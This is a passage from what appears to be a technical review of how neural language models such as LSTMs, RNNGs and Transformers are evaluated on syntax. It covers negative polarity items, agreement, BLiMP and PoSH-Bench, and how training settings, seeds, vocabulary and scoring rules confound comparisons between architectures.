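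Eleven of the twelve Transformers tested passed a preliminary check that they responded to negation and questions in both languages. All eleven followed this contrast between the languages. Words like "perhaps" had 0.42 to 2.33 times the licensing effect of negation in Mandarin, compared with −0.26 to 0.15 times in English. The models were less reliable with "only", "the first to" and "regret", which license "any" in English. These expressions had just 0.10 to 0.72 times the effect of negation, although other language models rated such sentences nearly as acceptable as negated ones.

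### Architecture or exposure to words

Tang's result matters for interpreting NPI scores because the same network applied different licensing conditions to English and Mandarin words, so it must have learned those conditions largely from its training text. Jumelet and colleagues similarly found that changing only the training text of LSTMs lowered their accuracy by 2 to 15 points. Retraining an LSTM with better settings but the same design has also raised its NPI accuracy considerably.

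Vocabulary can also affect NPI scores. Wick, Silverstein and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting and Exorcising Statistical Demons from Language Models*, trained a 200-unit LSTM on the small agreement corpus of Linzen and colleagues. More than two-thirds of Marvin and Linzen's examples contained a word outside the LSTM's vocabulary. The LSTM scored 57% and 58% on the two NPI tests, while GPT-2 scored 93% and 83% without further training. The models differed in design, size and training text, so the gap doesn't show that attention is better suited to NPIs than recurrence. BLiMP has 7,000 NPI pairs, but all of them test "ever", as Güven and colleagues note. *The Grammar of Transformers* reports that the median accuracy of Transformers on BLiMP is below 75% on NPIs and above 85% on every kind of agreement.

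NPIs could still reveal something about architecture, because ordinary text provides little direct evidence against the linear rule that "ever" may appear anywhere after a licensor. Sentences with attractors contradict the linear rule for agreement, but no grammatical sentence contradicts this one, since "ever" normally follows its licensor anyway. A network can learn that the rule is wrong only from the absence of "ever" after intrusive licensors.

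If two architectures were trained on the same text and recognised licensors equally well, a difference in the probability they assigned to "ever" after an intrusive licensor would be evidence of a difference in inductive bias. The usual whole-sentence scores can't provide this evidence because they mostly reflect exposure to particular words, including words unrelated to licensing.

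## How far scores move when the architecture is fixed

Marvin and Linzen's LSTM passed 40% of the simple NPI pairs. A later LSTM with the same number of layers and units, trained on the same Wikipedia text, passed 96%. The architecture can't explain this difference because both networks shared it. Besides architecture, a score depends on the network's size, training text, objective (what the training rewards), training settings and seed, and on the rule that turns probabilities into passes and failures.

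### The same LSTM with better settings

Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2019) trained the later LSTM for *Scalable Syntax-Aware Language Models Using Knowledge Distillation*. Like the original, it had two layers of 650 units. They chose its settings with a grid search, training with many combinations and keeping the one with the lowest perplexity. The original had a learning rate (the size of each correction to the weights) of 20 and processed 128 pieces of text at a time. The later one had a learning rate of 0.45, which fell gradually after the tenth pass through the text, and processed 20 sentences at a time.

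The table compares the original with the average of ten retrained copies that differed only in their seed. Accuracies are in percent.

| Test | Original | Retrained | Standard deviation over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement: verb next to subject | 94 | 100 | 0 |
| Long coordination | 61 | 82 | 5 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 57 | 89 | 2 |
| Across a subject relative clause | 56 | 87 | 2 |
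| Across an object relative clause | 50 | 77 | 11 |
| Reflexive across a relative clause | 55 | 64 | 2 |
| Simple NPI | 40 | 96 | 4 |
| NPI across a relative clause | 41 | 75 | 12 |
| Mean of all 15 tests | 68 | 85 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 78.65 | 53.73 | 0.16 |

The retrained LSTM matched or beat Marvin and Linzen's human participants on seven of the 15 tests. Retraining raised the mean score by 17 points, and about a third of that gain comes from the two NPI tests. The syntactic labels that Marvin and Linzen had added to their second LSTM helped less, raising the mean from 68% to 75%.

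Kuncoro and colleagues attribute the improvement to differences in optimisation and code, but they didn't separate the two. A difference in training text may also have contributed. They trained their LSTM on one sentence at a time and believed that Marvin and Linzen had done the same. According to Noji and Takamura (2020), in *An Analysis of the Utility of Explicit Negative Examples*, Marvin and Linzen's LSTM trained on running documents. If so, testing it on isolated sentences may have lowered its scores.

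The ten copies had almost the same perplexity, the usual measure of a language model, but their accuracy on NPIs across a relative clause had a standard deviation of 12 points. Two copies can therefore differ by 20 points or more on this construction.

### Five published LSTMs

Several other groups trained LSTMs on the same Wikipedia text and tested them on Marvin and Linzen's constructions, usually as a baseline for a new design. The last three columns give agreement accuracy in percent across a prepositional phrase (PP), a subject relative clause (SRC) and an object relative clause (ORC).

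| Study | Layers and units | Learning rate | Perplexity | PP | SRC | ORC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marvin and Linzen | 2 × 650 | 20 | 78.65 | 57 | 56 | 50 |
| Shen and colleagues | 2 × 650 | 20 | not given | 68 | 60 | 52 |
| Bhatt and colleagues | 2 × 650 | 0.001 (Adam) | 52.73 | 60 | 67 | 55 |
| Kuncoro and colleagues | 2 × 650 | 0.45 | 53.73 | 89 | 87 | 77 |
| Noji and Takamura | 3 × 1,150 | 20 | 49.5 | 93 | 92 | 85 |

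The LSTMs from Bhatt et al. and Kuncoro et al. have the same number of layers and units, and their perplexities are one point apart, but their scores on agreement across a prepositional phrase differ by 29 points. Seeds are unlikely to explain this gap, since the ten copies had a standard deviation of only two points on this test.

Many other differences remain uncontrolled. Bhatt and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, and larger batches. They don't say whether their LSTM read sentences one at a time. They measured perplexity on validation text, while Kuncoro and colleagues measured it on test text.

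The test sentences may also differ. Shen and colleagues used Marvin and Linzen's code and settings, but noticed that the code generated a test set different from the published one. Their LSTM scored 11 points higher than Marvin and Linzen's on agreement across a prepositional phrase. Bhatt and colleagues also generated their sentences from templates, while Noji and Takamura used the original set.

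On this one construction, the four LSTMs of the same size range from 57% to 89%. The seven designs that Bhatt and colleagues compared, from the SRN to the GRU, range only from 51% to 75%. Their GRU beat their LSTM by 15 points, but the LSTM of Kuncoro and colleagues beat that GRU by 14. Even when every design is trained with the same settings, those settings may suit one design and not another.

NPI scores differ even more. Shen and colleagues and Bhatt and colleagues both compared grammatical, intrusive and ungrammatical versions of each sentence in pairs. On simple NPIs, Shen and colleagues' LSTM preferred the grammatical version to the intrusive one in 100% of cases, the intrusive to the ungrammatical in 1%, and the grammatical to the ungrammatical in 63%. The figures for Bhatt and colleagues' LSTM were 56%, 48% and 55%. A reader who saw only the first comparison would conclude that one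 LSTM had mastered NPIs and the other was guessing.

### A network with the same average and different errors

Kuncoro and colleagues also tested an RNNG, which builds phrases on a stack. It trains slowly, so they gave it only 600,000 sentences, about a fifth of the text, and 256 units per layer. For comparison, they trained a smaller LSTM on the same sentences, with 300 units per layer and a capacity similar to the RNNG's. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten seeds.

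| Test | Small LSTM | RNNG | Full LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (10 tests) | 77 | 95 | 87 |
| Reflexives (3 tests) | 78 | 70 | 79 |
| Simple NPI | 93 | 28 | 96 |
| NPI across a relative clause | 82 | 78 | 75 |
| Mean of all 15 tests | 79 | 85 | 85 |
| Perplexity | 94.54 | 92.30 | 53.73 |

The RNNG and the full LSTM have the same mean score, although one scores eight points higher on agreement and the other scores 68 points higher on simple NPIs.

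The RNNG and the small LSTM make a much better controlled comparison than the published baselines. The researchers trained both models on the same sentences and searched for good settings for each, and the two had similar capacity and perplexity. Across an object relative clause, the RNNG chose the right verb in 95% of pairs and the small LSTM in 54%. That difference is far too large to come from random seeds. But the RNNG also learned from parsed trees, as in the researchers' earlier study, and this may account for part of the gap.

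The RNNG's advantage is also limited to some phenomena. It passed 46% of the pairs with a reflexive in a complement clause ("The bankers thought the pilot embarrassed himself"), compared with 77% for the small LSTM. A general preference for hierarchical rules should have helped it on reflexives and NPIs too. Its 28% on simple NPIs probably depends more on how likely each opening word is than on licensing, for the reasons given in the discussion of NPI pairs.

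### Changing the training objective

An LSTM may fail on relative clauses because it is unable to learn them or because ordinary text gives it too weak a signal. Enguehard, Goldberg and Linzen (2017), in *Exploring the Syntactic Abilities of RNNs with Multi-task Learning*, tested this on a one-layer LSTM with 500 units. They first trained it to label each word with its syntactic role, for example as a verb that needs an object. Starting from those weights, they then trained it to predict verb number.

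Training the network on another task as well as verb number cut the error rate from 2.04% to 1.24%. On difficult sentences with relative clauses, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 76.2%. When the network saw only 1% of the agreement data, its accuracy on sentences with four attractors rose from 20.4% to 51.2%. With plain part-of-speech labels instead, such as "noun" and "verb", it rose to 40.1%.

In a second experiment, Enguehard and colleagues trained a 50-unit language model to predict both the next word and the number of the next verb. They used only sentences with a noun between subject and verb. When trained on next words alone, the model gave the correct verb form the higher probability barely more often than chance. Joint training raised its accuracy close to that of a network trained directly on verb number, with no clear change in perplexity.

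Kuncoro and colleagues changed the objective in a different way, using distillation. Training normally rewards a language model only for the probability it gives to the word that actually comes next. After "Parts of the river valley", that word might be "have". In distillation, the LSTM also learns to match the RNNG's probabilities, which are high for "are" and "meander" and low for "has" and "is", so one sentence gives it evidence about many verbs.

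Distillation from an RNNG raised the full LSTM's mean score from 85% to 89%, although its perplexity worsened from 53.73 to 56.74. When the teacher was another LSTM, the mean rose only to 86%, so most of the benefit seems to come from the RNNG's knowledge of structure. On the smaller training set, distillation raised the LSTM's agreement average from 77% to 84% but lowered its NPI average from 88% to 79%.

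Noji and Takamura gave their LSTM explicit negative examples. If a training sentence contained "An industrial park with several companies is", they had a program supply the wrong form "are". They tried four ways of using such pairs, and the best one added a penalty at each such verb or reflexive:

penalty = max(0, 10 − (log p(right form) − log p(wrong form)))

The penalty reaches zero only when the right form is about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as probable as the wrong one. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five seeds.

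| Test | Ordinary training | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Long coordination | 82.2 | 99.0 |
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | 92.6 | 98.6 |
| Across a subject relative clause | 91.5 | 99.8 |
| Across an object relative clause | 84.5 | 93.7 |
| The same, without "that" | 75.7 | 89.4 |
| Reflexive across a relative clause | 74.9 | 73.9 |
| NPI across a relative clause | 63.5 | 64.1 |

Perplexity rose by less than one point. The researchers made no negative examples for NPIs, so the last row is unsurprising. They did make negative examples for reflexives, but these didn't help when a relative clause came between the reflexive and its subject.

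Object relative clauses stayed harder for the LSTM than subject relative clauses. The training text had about 107,000 object relative clauses and 373,000 subject relative clauses, so Noji and Takamura added as many as 680,000 sentences with object relative clauses. On the test sentences that used the same words as the subject relative clauses, accuracy reached at most 97.1%, compared with 99.8% for subject relative clauses. They see this as a sign of a limit in the LSTM's architecture. But the gap is small and they tested no other architecture in the same way, so it could also come from the objective or the added sentences.

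Training can also discourage a network from relying on neighbouring words. Wick and colleagues generated fake sentences with a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, then trained a 1,500-unit LSTM to make real text more probable and the fake text less probable. Its agreement errors fell from 12.9% to 7.0% on sentences with five attractors. They rose from 0.7% to 1.2% on sentences with none, because neighbouring words predict the verb well when the subject is next to it.

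These experiments show that an LSTM's errors after ordinary training are a poor guide to what it can represent, but they don't rule out a preference for linear rules. Enguehard and colleagues conclude that the LSTM's own bias is too weak for it to learn good syntactic representations from unlabelled text.

### Which words the score counts

A test of agreement usually covers a handful of verbs. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, showed how much this choice matters. Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model gives these (invented) probabilities: "are" 0.60, "is" 0.10, "exist" 0.10 and "exists" 0.20. If the test uses only the verb "be", the model scores 100%. If it counts both verbs equally, the model scores 50%, because it prefers "exists" to "exist". The third option is the share of probability on correct forms:

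(0.60 + 0.10) / (0.60 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20) = 70%

The equal-weight score measures whether the model can apply the agreement rule to any verb. The probability-weighted score measures how often the model would produce a correct form if it wrote the next word itself. Newman and colleagues computed all three for four Transformers. These are the scores of the largest GPT-2, in percent, with 1,265 verbs in the last two columns:

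| Test | Standard | Equal weight | Weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb next to subject | 100 | 86 | 90 |
| In a complement clause | 89 | 65 | 96 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 96 | 76 | 84 |
| Across a subject relative clause | 97 | 77 | 82 |

Some of the lost points unfairly penalize GPT-2, which is given only the words before the verb. After "The officer", the word "experience" could be a noun, as in "The officer experience is overwhelming". This can't explain the points lost in the last two rows, where other words separate the subject and verb.

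The choice of score can even reverse a comparison. Across a subject relative clause, GPT-2 beats one version of BERT by 97% to 84% on the standard score, but loses by 77% to 84% when all verbs count equally. (The verb lists for the two models differ somewhat, so the second comparison is only approximate.)

Recurrent networks' scores also depend on which verbs are tested. On long coordination, Noji and Takamura's baseline LSTM was right on 89.9% of pairs for most verbs, but on only 13.0% when the second verb was "like", which is usually a preposition in Wikipedia. Van Schijndel and colleagues tested their LSTMs only on common verbs, which probably raised their scores. Researchers have started to use longer lists. *Beyond Patching* (2026), for example, scores Marvin and Linzen's agreement sentences with a pool of about 1,100 verb pairs.

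Whole-sentence and verb-only scores also disagreed for Marvin and Linzen's LSTM. Its whole-sentence accuracy was about 50% on agreement across an object relative clause, but they note that it typically gave the correct verb a higher probability than the wrong one. Later words can also help make the correct sentence more probable than the incorrect one. In "The girls are friends", the plural "friends" is evidence for "are". Wick and colleagues scored whole sentences partly for this reason, and warn that their error rates are not comparable with earlier ones measured only at the verb.

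A stricter scoring rule lowers scores. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) counts an agreement item as passed only if the model chooses the right verb for both the singular and the plural version of the subject. Random guessing scores 25% under this rule instead of 50%, and a model that always prefers the singular verb scores 0%. A model with 80% accuracy on each version passes 64% of the items if its errors on the two versions are independent.

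### How many seeds a comparison needs

Suppose an experimenter trains one copy each of two designs that are in fact equally good. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 points over seeds, as on NPIs across a relative clause, the two copies will differ by five points or more about 77% of the time. With a standard deviation of five points, they will do so about 48% of the time. (These figures assume that accuracy follows a normal distribution.)

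More seeds make the averages more reliable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points at the usual 5% significance level, each design needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / d²

seeds, where σ is the standard deviation over seeds. The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The factor of 2 is there because both averages vary.

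| Standard deviation | Example from the retrained LSTM | Seeds per design to detect 5 points | Smallest difference that 10 seeds can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Agreement across a prepositional phrase | 3 | 2.5 points |
| 5 points | Long coordination | 16 | 6.3 points |
| 12 points | NPI across a relative clause | 91 | 15 points |

The experimenter also has to estimate the standard deviation from the same runs, which adds about one seed to each figure in the third column.

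By this standard, even ten seeds are too few for some constructions. In Kuncoro and colleagues' experiments, the full LSTM scored seven points lower than the small one on NPIs across a relative clause, despite having more units and five times as much text. The standard deviations were 12 and 9 points, so the gap is only about 1.5 times its standard error and may well be chance.

Enguehard and colleagues ran a similar check when joint training seemed to reduce their language model's prediction error slightly. After 20 runs with different seeds, they found the reduction was about as large as the variation expected between averages of three runs. They concluded there was no clear evidence of an improvement.

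Scores usually vary most between seeds on tests that models have only partly learned. *From Parallels to Divergence* reports this for language models trained with three seeds for each of 96 configurations. Scores were mostly similar across seeds, and the few phenomena with larger differences tended to have lower accuracy, such as 75%. Averages over many phenomena vary less, but they still vary. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), BLiMP scores differed by up to 1.6 points between three seeds of one configuration. Training on artificial bracket strings before ordinary text changed the score by −0.3 to +0.9 points, depending on the seed.

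Averaging over more seeds doesn't correct for badly chosen settings. Ten copies of Bhatt and colleagues' LSTM might all score close to 60% across a prepositional phrase, and their average would still be far below the 89% that an LSTM of the same size can reach. Tuning each design separately reduces this risk, but most researchers tune for perplexity, which was almost the same for these two LSTMs.

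## Comparing architectures across many phenomena

In Kuncoro and colleagues' experiments, the RNNG and the full LSTM had the same mean score but failed on different constructions. A network's profile, its separate scores on many phenomena, contains information that an average loses. The profile could identify the network's inductive bias, provided that each bias produces a distinct pattern of scores. Several large comparisons of LSTMs and Transformers can be used to check this.

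### Early comparisons of recurrence and attention

The earliest work compared recurrent and attention-only networks on just a few tasks. In *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure*, Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018) trained an LSTM and an attention-only network on subject-verb agreement and on logical inference with nested formulas. The LSTM did better on both, and they concluded that recurrence is important for learning hierarchical structure.

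In *Transferring Inductive Biases through Knowledge Distillation* (2020), Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema trained Transformers to match the output probabilities of LSTMs. These Transformers did better on agreement than Transformers trained in the usual way. They behave more like recurrent networks even though they have no recurrent state, so their scores reflect the LSTMs' inductive biases as well as their own architecture.

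### Thirty-four test suites

*A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* widened the comparison in 2020 to 34 test suites. The researchers trained an LSTM, an ON-LSTM, an RNNG, a Transformer with GPT-2's architecture and a 5-gram model on newspaper text. They trained four versions of each, on about 1, 5, 14 and 42 million words.

The suites cover agreement, licensing (NPIs and reflexives), nested clauses, long-distance dependencies and sentences that mislead readers at first. In "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home", people tend to take "kicked" for the main verb and stumble at "found". A network that has learned the construction should give "found" a low probability, and a higher one if "who was" comes before "kicked" or if "forgotten", which can't be a main verb, replaces "kicked". The network passes an item only if its probabilities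 meet several such conditions at once.

The NPI suites avoid most of the problems of Marvin and Linzen's pairs, because they compare only the probability of the NPI and include an intrusive licensor. Each item has four versions:

| Version | Words before "ever" | "No" licenses "ever" | Intrusive "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No managers that respected the guard have | yes | no |
| B | The managers that respected no guard have | no | yes |
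| C | The managers that respected the guard have | no | no |
| D | No managers that respected no guard have | yes | yes |

To pass, the network must make "ever" more probable in A than in C, in D than in B, and in A than in B. A network that allowed "ever" after any negative word would see no difference between A, B and D, so it would pass only by luck. Five of the 24 possible orders of the four probabilities meet all the conditions, so random preferences would pass about 21% of items. (The paper puts this figure at 5/32, which is too low.)

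The best network, a large GPT-2 that OpenAI had trained on web text, scored more than twice as high as the worst, an LSTM. An RNNG matched a purely sequential model trained on about 100 times as many words. Perplexity predicted these scores poorly. The table shows the networks trained on 42 million words.

| Model | Layers and units | Parameters (millions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2 × 256 | 88.1 | 57.09 |
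| ON-LSTM | 3 × 1,150 | 89.2 | 56.38 |
| RNNG | 2 × 256 | 134.9 | 69.57 |
| GPT-2 design | 12 × 768 | 124.4 | 32.14 |

The RNNG predicted text worse than the LSTM but clearly outscored it on the test suites.

To compare the effects of architecture and amount of training text, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted each score from both, then dropped one factor at a time. They measured fit with the AIC, which penalises complexity and is lower for better regressions. The AIC was −581 without the amount of text and −574 without architecture, so architecture explained slightly more. When they let both effects vary between groups of suites, the gap grew from 7 to 31 (−654 without the amount of text and −623 without architecture). Architecture therefore mattered mainly by affecting which constructions a network handled well.

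Architecture made little difference to the licensing of negative polarity items (NPIs), where most of the networks did poorly. This is disappointing because NPIs seemed a promising place to look for inductive bias.

The models in this study differ in more than architecture. The RNNG learned from parsed trees. The LSTM had 256 units per layer, while the ON-LSTM had 1,150. Van Schijndel and colleagues found that accuracy keeps rising up to 400 units. The Transformer used a vocabulary of word pieces derived from a much larger text collection. In preliminary tests with a whole-word vocabulary, the Transformer still predicted text well, but its grammar scores dropped sharply.

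Scores also vary widely within a single architecture. In *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?*, Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner (2021) ran the same suites on 12 RoBERTa models, which are Transformers that predict missing words from the context on both sides. Two models with the same number of layers and units, both trained on 100 million words, differed by 15 points on average. The better one also beat all three models trained on a billion words. Among models with the same design trained on the same amount of text, perplexity had no clear relation to the scores.

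### Training with the direct evidence removed

*Language Models can Generalize from Indirect Evidence* (Patil, 2024) starts from the idea that if a network's inductive bias matters most when data are scarce, removing the relevant sentences from its training text should reveal that bias. A network with a better bias should lose less accuracy when its training data get worse.

Patil wrote 15 filters, each aimed at one or more of the 67 tests in BLiMP. One filter removes sentences in which an attractor in a prepositional phrase comes between subject and verb, as in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". Another removes passives of only the verbs that BLiMP tests in the passive, so a network could still learn the construction from other passives. Patil then cut the 15 filtered texts and the unfiltered one to the same number of Wikipedia sentences, about 2.4 million. Training two architectures on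 each of the 16 texts, with five seeds each, produced 160 networks.

The comparison is unusually well matched, with 68.0 million parameters in the LSTM and 67.2 million in the Transformer. The Transformer predicted text better, with a mean perplexity of 47.13 against 53.56, but its overall accuracy on BLiMP was only slightly higher, at 71.9% against 70.4%. On the tests that each filter targeted, the Transformer averaged 68.8% and the LSTM 66.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.258).

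These averages conceal large differences in opposite directions. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five seeds, for four of the tests.

| Removed from training | LSTM, full text | LSTM, filtered | Transformer, full text | Transformer, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractors in prepositional phrases | 81.3 | 58.1 | 82.1 | 74.2 |
| Attractors in relative clauses | 69.3 | 61.0 | 69.7 | 60.9 |
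| NPIs after "only" | 98.4 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 63.1 |
| Ten quantifiers after "there is" or "there are" | 96.5 | 80.1 | 95.3 | 83.2 |

Without attractors in prepositional phrases, the LSTM lost 23 points and the Transformer eight. Without NPIs after "only", the LSTM lost seven points and the Transformer 29. By Patil's reasoning, the Transformer has the better bias for the first construction and the LSTM for the second, so neither has a generally better bias for grammar. However, both designs used the same learning rate and batch size, which may have suited one better than the other.

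The reasoning also assumes that the filtered text is equally useful to both architectures. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied what the filters leave in, using the same Wikipedia text and Transformer design. They estimated how much each training sentence strengthened a network's preference for the grammatical sentence in each BLiMP pair. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that the filter catches and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the text, as indirect evidence. They then retrained the network without these sentences.

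Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12, and it appeared for all 15 phenomena in all five networks. For the five phenomena with enough direct evidence to compare, removing 60,000 direct examples lowered accuracy less than removing the influential sentences did. The influential sentences tended to share structure with the phenomenon more than they shared words with the test sentences.

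A small loss after filtering can therefore mean that the text still contains good indirect evidence. Dai and colleagues trained only Transformers, so we don't know whether LSTMs learn from the same sentences. If they don't, the same filter could remove more useful material for one architecture than for the other.

### PoSH-Bench

BLiMP mostly tests constructions that any large text contains. Bazin and colleagues make this point and suggest also testing the rare constructions at the centre of the debate over innate constraints. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, built a benchmark called PoSH-Bench for this purpose. It has 4,500 minimal pairs, covering four phenomena:

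| Phenomenon | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Will the man who did read the book leave? | Did the man who read the book will leave? |
| Islands | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Binding | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

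Islands are phrases that a question word can't move out of, such as "after seeing Jack". Binding rules determine which noun a reflexive refers to. "Want to" can't contract to "wanna" when the question asks who is to do the action, as in "Who do you want to laugh?"

Yang and colleagues trained Transformers, LSTMs and 5-gram models on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. The text was meant to resemble what children hear and read, and included conversations with children, film subtitles and simple stories. Up to 50 million words, each text came in two versions. One kept the sentences that directly show the correct rule, which make up about 0.2% of the text for question formation and 0.07% for binding, and the other left them out. The team tuned both neural designs and trained each with three seeds. This table gives accuracy in percent:

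| Phenomenon | Transformer, 10M filtered | LSTM, 10M filtered | 5-gram, 10M filtered | Transformer, 100M | LSTM, 100M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 74.7 | 58.3 | 81.5 | 82.8 |
| Question formation | 55.7 | 53.4 | 60.7 | 51.9 | 45.1 |
| Binding | 52.8 | 49.8 | 45.3 | 73.1 | 75.9 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 65.3 | 77.4 | 92.1 | 82.1 |
| Average | 63.6 | 60.8 | 60.4 | 74.7 | 71.5 |

At 100 million words, the Transformer has the higher average, but the LSTM leads on binding and islands. Its narrow lead on islands is well within the variation between seeds. On binding, the seeds of each design had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. By the formula in the previous section, detecting a true difference of 2.8 points would take about six seeds per design, twice as many as the study had.

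At 10 million words, the 5-gram model's average is within half a point of the LSTM's. It beats the LSTM on question formation and "wanna", although it sees only four words of context. Its lead on "wanna" is uncertain, since the LSTM's scores had a standard deviation of 19.3 points across seeds. Still, it suggests that a model can get the "wanna" pairs right without learning the rule they test. As in Marvin and Linzen's NPI pairs, the two sentences differ in their first word, so the scores partly reflect how common "When do you" and "Who do you" are. LSTMs trained on 10 million words of Wikipedia, where "wanna" is very rare, chose the right sentence in only 7.6% of the pairs.

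Filtering out direct evidence changed the scores on "wanna", even though the training text contained no direct evidence for this rule and the filter could only have removed sentences about other phenomena. The Transformer scored higher on the filtered text at all three sizes (77.7 against 64.9 at 10 million words), while the LSTM scored lower (65.3 against 74.3). Yang and colleagues suggest that the filter raised the share of "wanna" among the remaining questions. That would explain the Transformer's gain, but it should have helped the LSTM too. Scores varied widely between seeds, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

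The overall ranking also changes with the amount of training text. The LSTM's average was one to four points higher than the Transformer's at 10 million words with direct evidence kept, and at 30 million words with or without it. At 50 million words, the Transformer led by two to seven points.

### Biases that help one benchmark and not another

Yang and colleagues also built three known biases into a small Transformer and trained it on 10 million words. Because they know which bias is present, they can observe the profile of results it produces, whereas researchers usually infer the bias from the profile.

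One network first trained on strings of matching brackets, to give it a weak preference for nested structure. Another, the Tree-Planted Transformer, learned from parsed sentences to attend to words that are close in the tree. The last had a recency bias, which lowers a word's attention score by its distance from the current word times a factor that shrinks during training. When the factor is 0.6, the score of a word ten positions back drops by 6, which divides its weight relative to the current word by about 400. When the factor has shrunk to 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, the same word loses only about 6% of its weight.

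The Tree-Planted Transformer did best on BLiMP and two other broad benchmarks, followed by the network with the recency bias. On PoSH-Bench, the differences were much smaller and less consistent. The tree information helped with binding and question formation but not with islands, which improved with bracket training combined with the recency bias.

A recency bias improves results on broad benchmarks, which is a problem for anyone who treats BLiMP as a measure of hierarchical bias. A preference for nearby words is close to the opposite of a preference for phrase structure, at least in sentences with attractors. It can still raise the average BLiMP score, probably because many of the benchmark's pairs depend on words that are close together.

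### What a BLiMP average measures

BLiMP's average gives each of its 67 tests equal weight, so phenomena with more tests count for more. Eight tests cover agreement between a determiner and its noun ("this book", "these books"), six cover subject-verb agreement and two cover ellipsis. Being good at choosing between "this" and "these" therefore raises a network's average more than being equally good at finding a verb's subject.

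PoSH-Bench shows that the choice of phenomena can change how models rank. The original GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, scores 95.1% on islands, 78.7% on question formation and 77.5% on binding, all higher than the Transformer trained on 100 million words of child-like text. But its average is lower (73.7% against 74.7%) because it scores 43.6% on "wanna". Leaving out "wanna" also reverses the order of two architectures trained on 10 million words of Wikipedia. The Transformer's average is 50.1% and the LSTM's is 46.7%, but without "wanna" the averages are 58.2% and 59.7%.

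The training objective also affects the average BLiMP score. Bazin and colleagues compared published results and found that Transformers trained to fill in missing words do better on BLiMP than those trained to predict the next word. One missing-word model reached 80% after training on 10 million words, while the best next-word model in their comparison reached 75% after 100 million. The gap between these two Transformers is more than three times Patil's gap between the Transformer and the LSTM.

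Separate scores for each phenomenon may add less to an average than one would hope. *The Grammar of Transformers* reports that, across 368 published BLiMP scores, models rank in much the same order on every phenomenon. A model that is good at agreement is usually good at NPIs too. Much of a Transformer's profile therefore reflects how good the model is overall. The part of the profile that could identify a bias is its departure from this general level, such as the LSTM's small loss on "only" in Patil's experiment. These departures are smaller than the overall differences between models and harder to separate from chance.

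### From a profile to a bias

The inference from a profile to a bias has four steps:

1. Design A and design B have different profiles.
2. Only the design differed between them.
3. Of all the ways in which the designs could differ, only a particular bias would produce this difference in profile.
4. So one design has that bias and the other lacks it.

The first step is often sound if the networks have enough seeds. The second is hard to verify, as the previous section showed, and the retrained LSTM there shows how much settings alone can change a score. Even an experiment that matched size, text and settings would not establish the third.

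Suppose designs A and B do equally well when the verb directly follows its subject, but B does much better when an attractor stands between subject and verb. B might have a stronger preference for the hierarchical rule, but it might instead have more usable memory, like van Schijndel and colleagues' larger LSTMs, or learn faster. If B learns faster, A might still be in the phase Michaelov and Arnett observed, in which models rely on the most recent noun. Matching the number of parameters would not rule out more usable memory or faster learning, because designs of the same size can differ in how efficiently they use their parameters and how fast they learn.

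The inference is less safe because a single bias doesn't move all the scores in one direction. The Tree-Planted Transformer's bias helped with binding but not with islands. The ON-LSTM, which ranked first on average in Bhatt and colleagues' comparison, and the RNNG both did well on agreement and badly on NPIs. If a network had two biases, one might raise its agreement score and the other lower it by the same amount, leaving it with the same score as a network with neither.

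Possible explanations also outnumber clearly distinct measurements. Architectures differ in their form of memory, learning speed, sensitivity to word order and ability to store particular words, and each difference may affect every phenomenon to a different degree. Four scores can't determine the size of five or more such effects, and dozens of scores help only if they respond to the effects in different ways. When models rank in nearly the same order on every phenomenon, the scores mostly respond in similar ways.

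### Does evidence from several benchmarks converge?

Each benchmark leaves several explanations open, so it is better not to rely on only one. An explanation that fits the results on all of them would be hard to dismiss, and the available studies make it possible to test this approach.

No single preference about reflexives fits all the binding results for LSTMs and Transformers. The LSTM leads by 2.8 points on PoSH-Bench's binding tests at 100 million words. In Patil's experiment with unfiltered text, it leads by 13 points (67.3 against 54.2) on a BLiMP binding test with pairs like "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence with "herself", where the nearest noun is the wrong antecedent. If these leads reflected a bias in LSTMs, they should also appear in other binding tests and be largest when training text is scarce. But the Transformer leads by eight to nine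 points on two of BLiMP's other binding tests. It also leads on binding in PoSH-Bench at 50 million words with direct evidence removed (65.1 against 55.4), and at 10 million words.

Results on agreement are no more consistent. Tran and colleagues found the LSTM ahead of the attention-only network, but Patil's matched networks score within a point of each other on both agreement tests with attractors when they train on the full text. When they train on Patil's filtered text, they differ on prepositional phrases but not on relative clauses.

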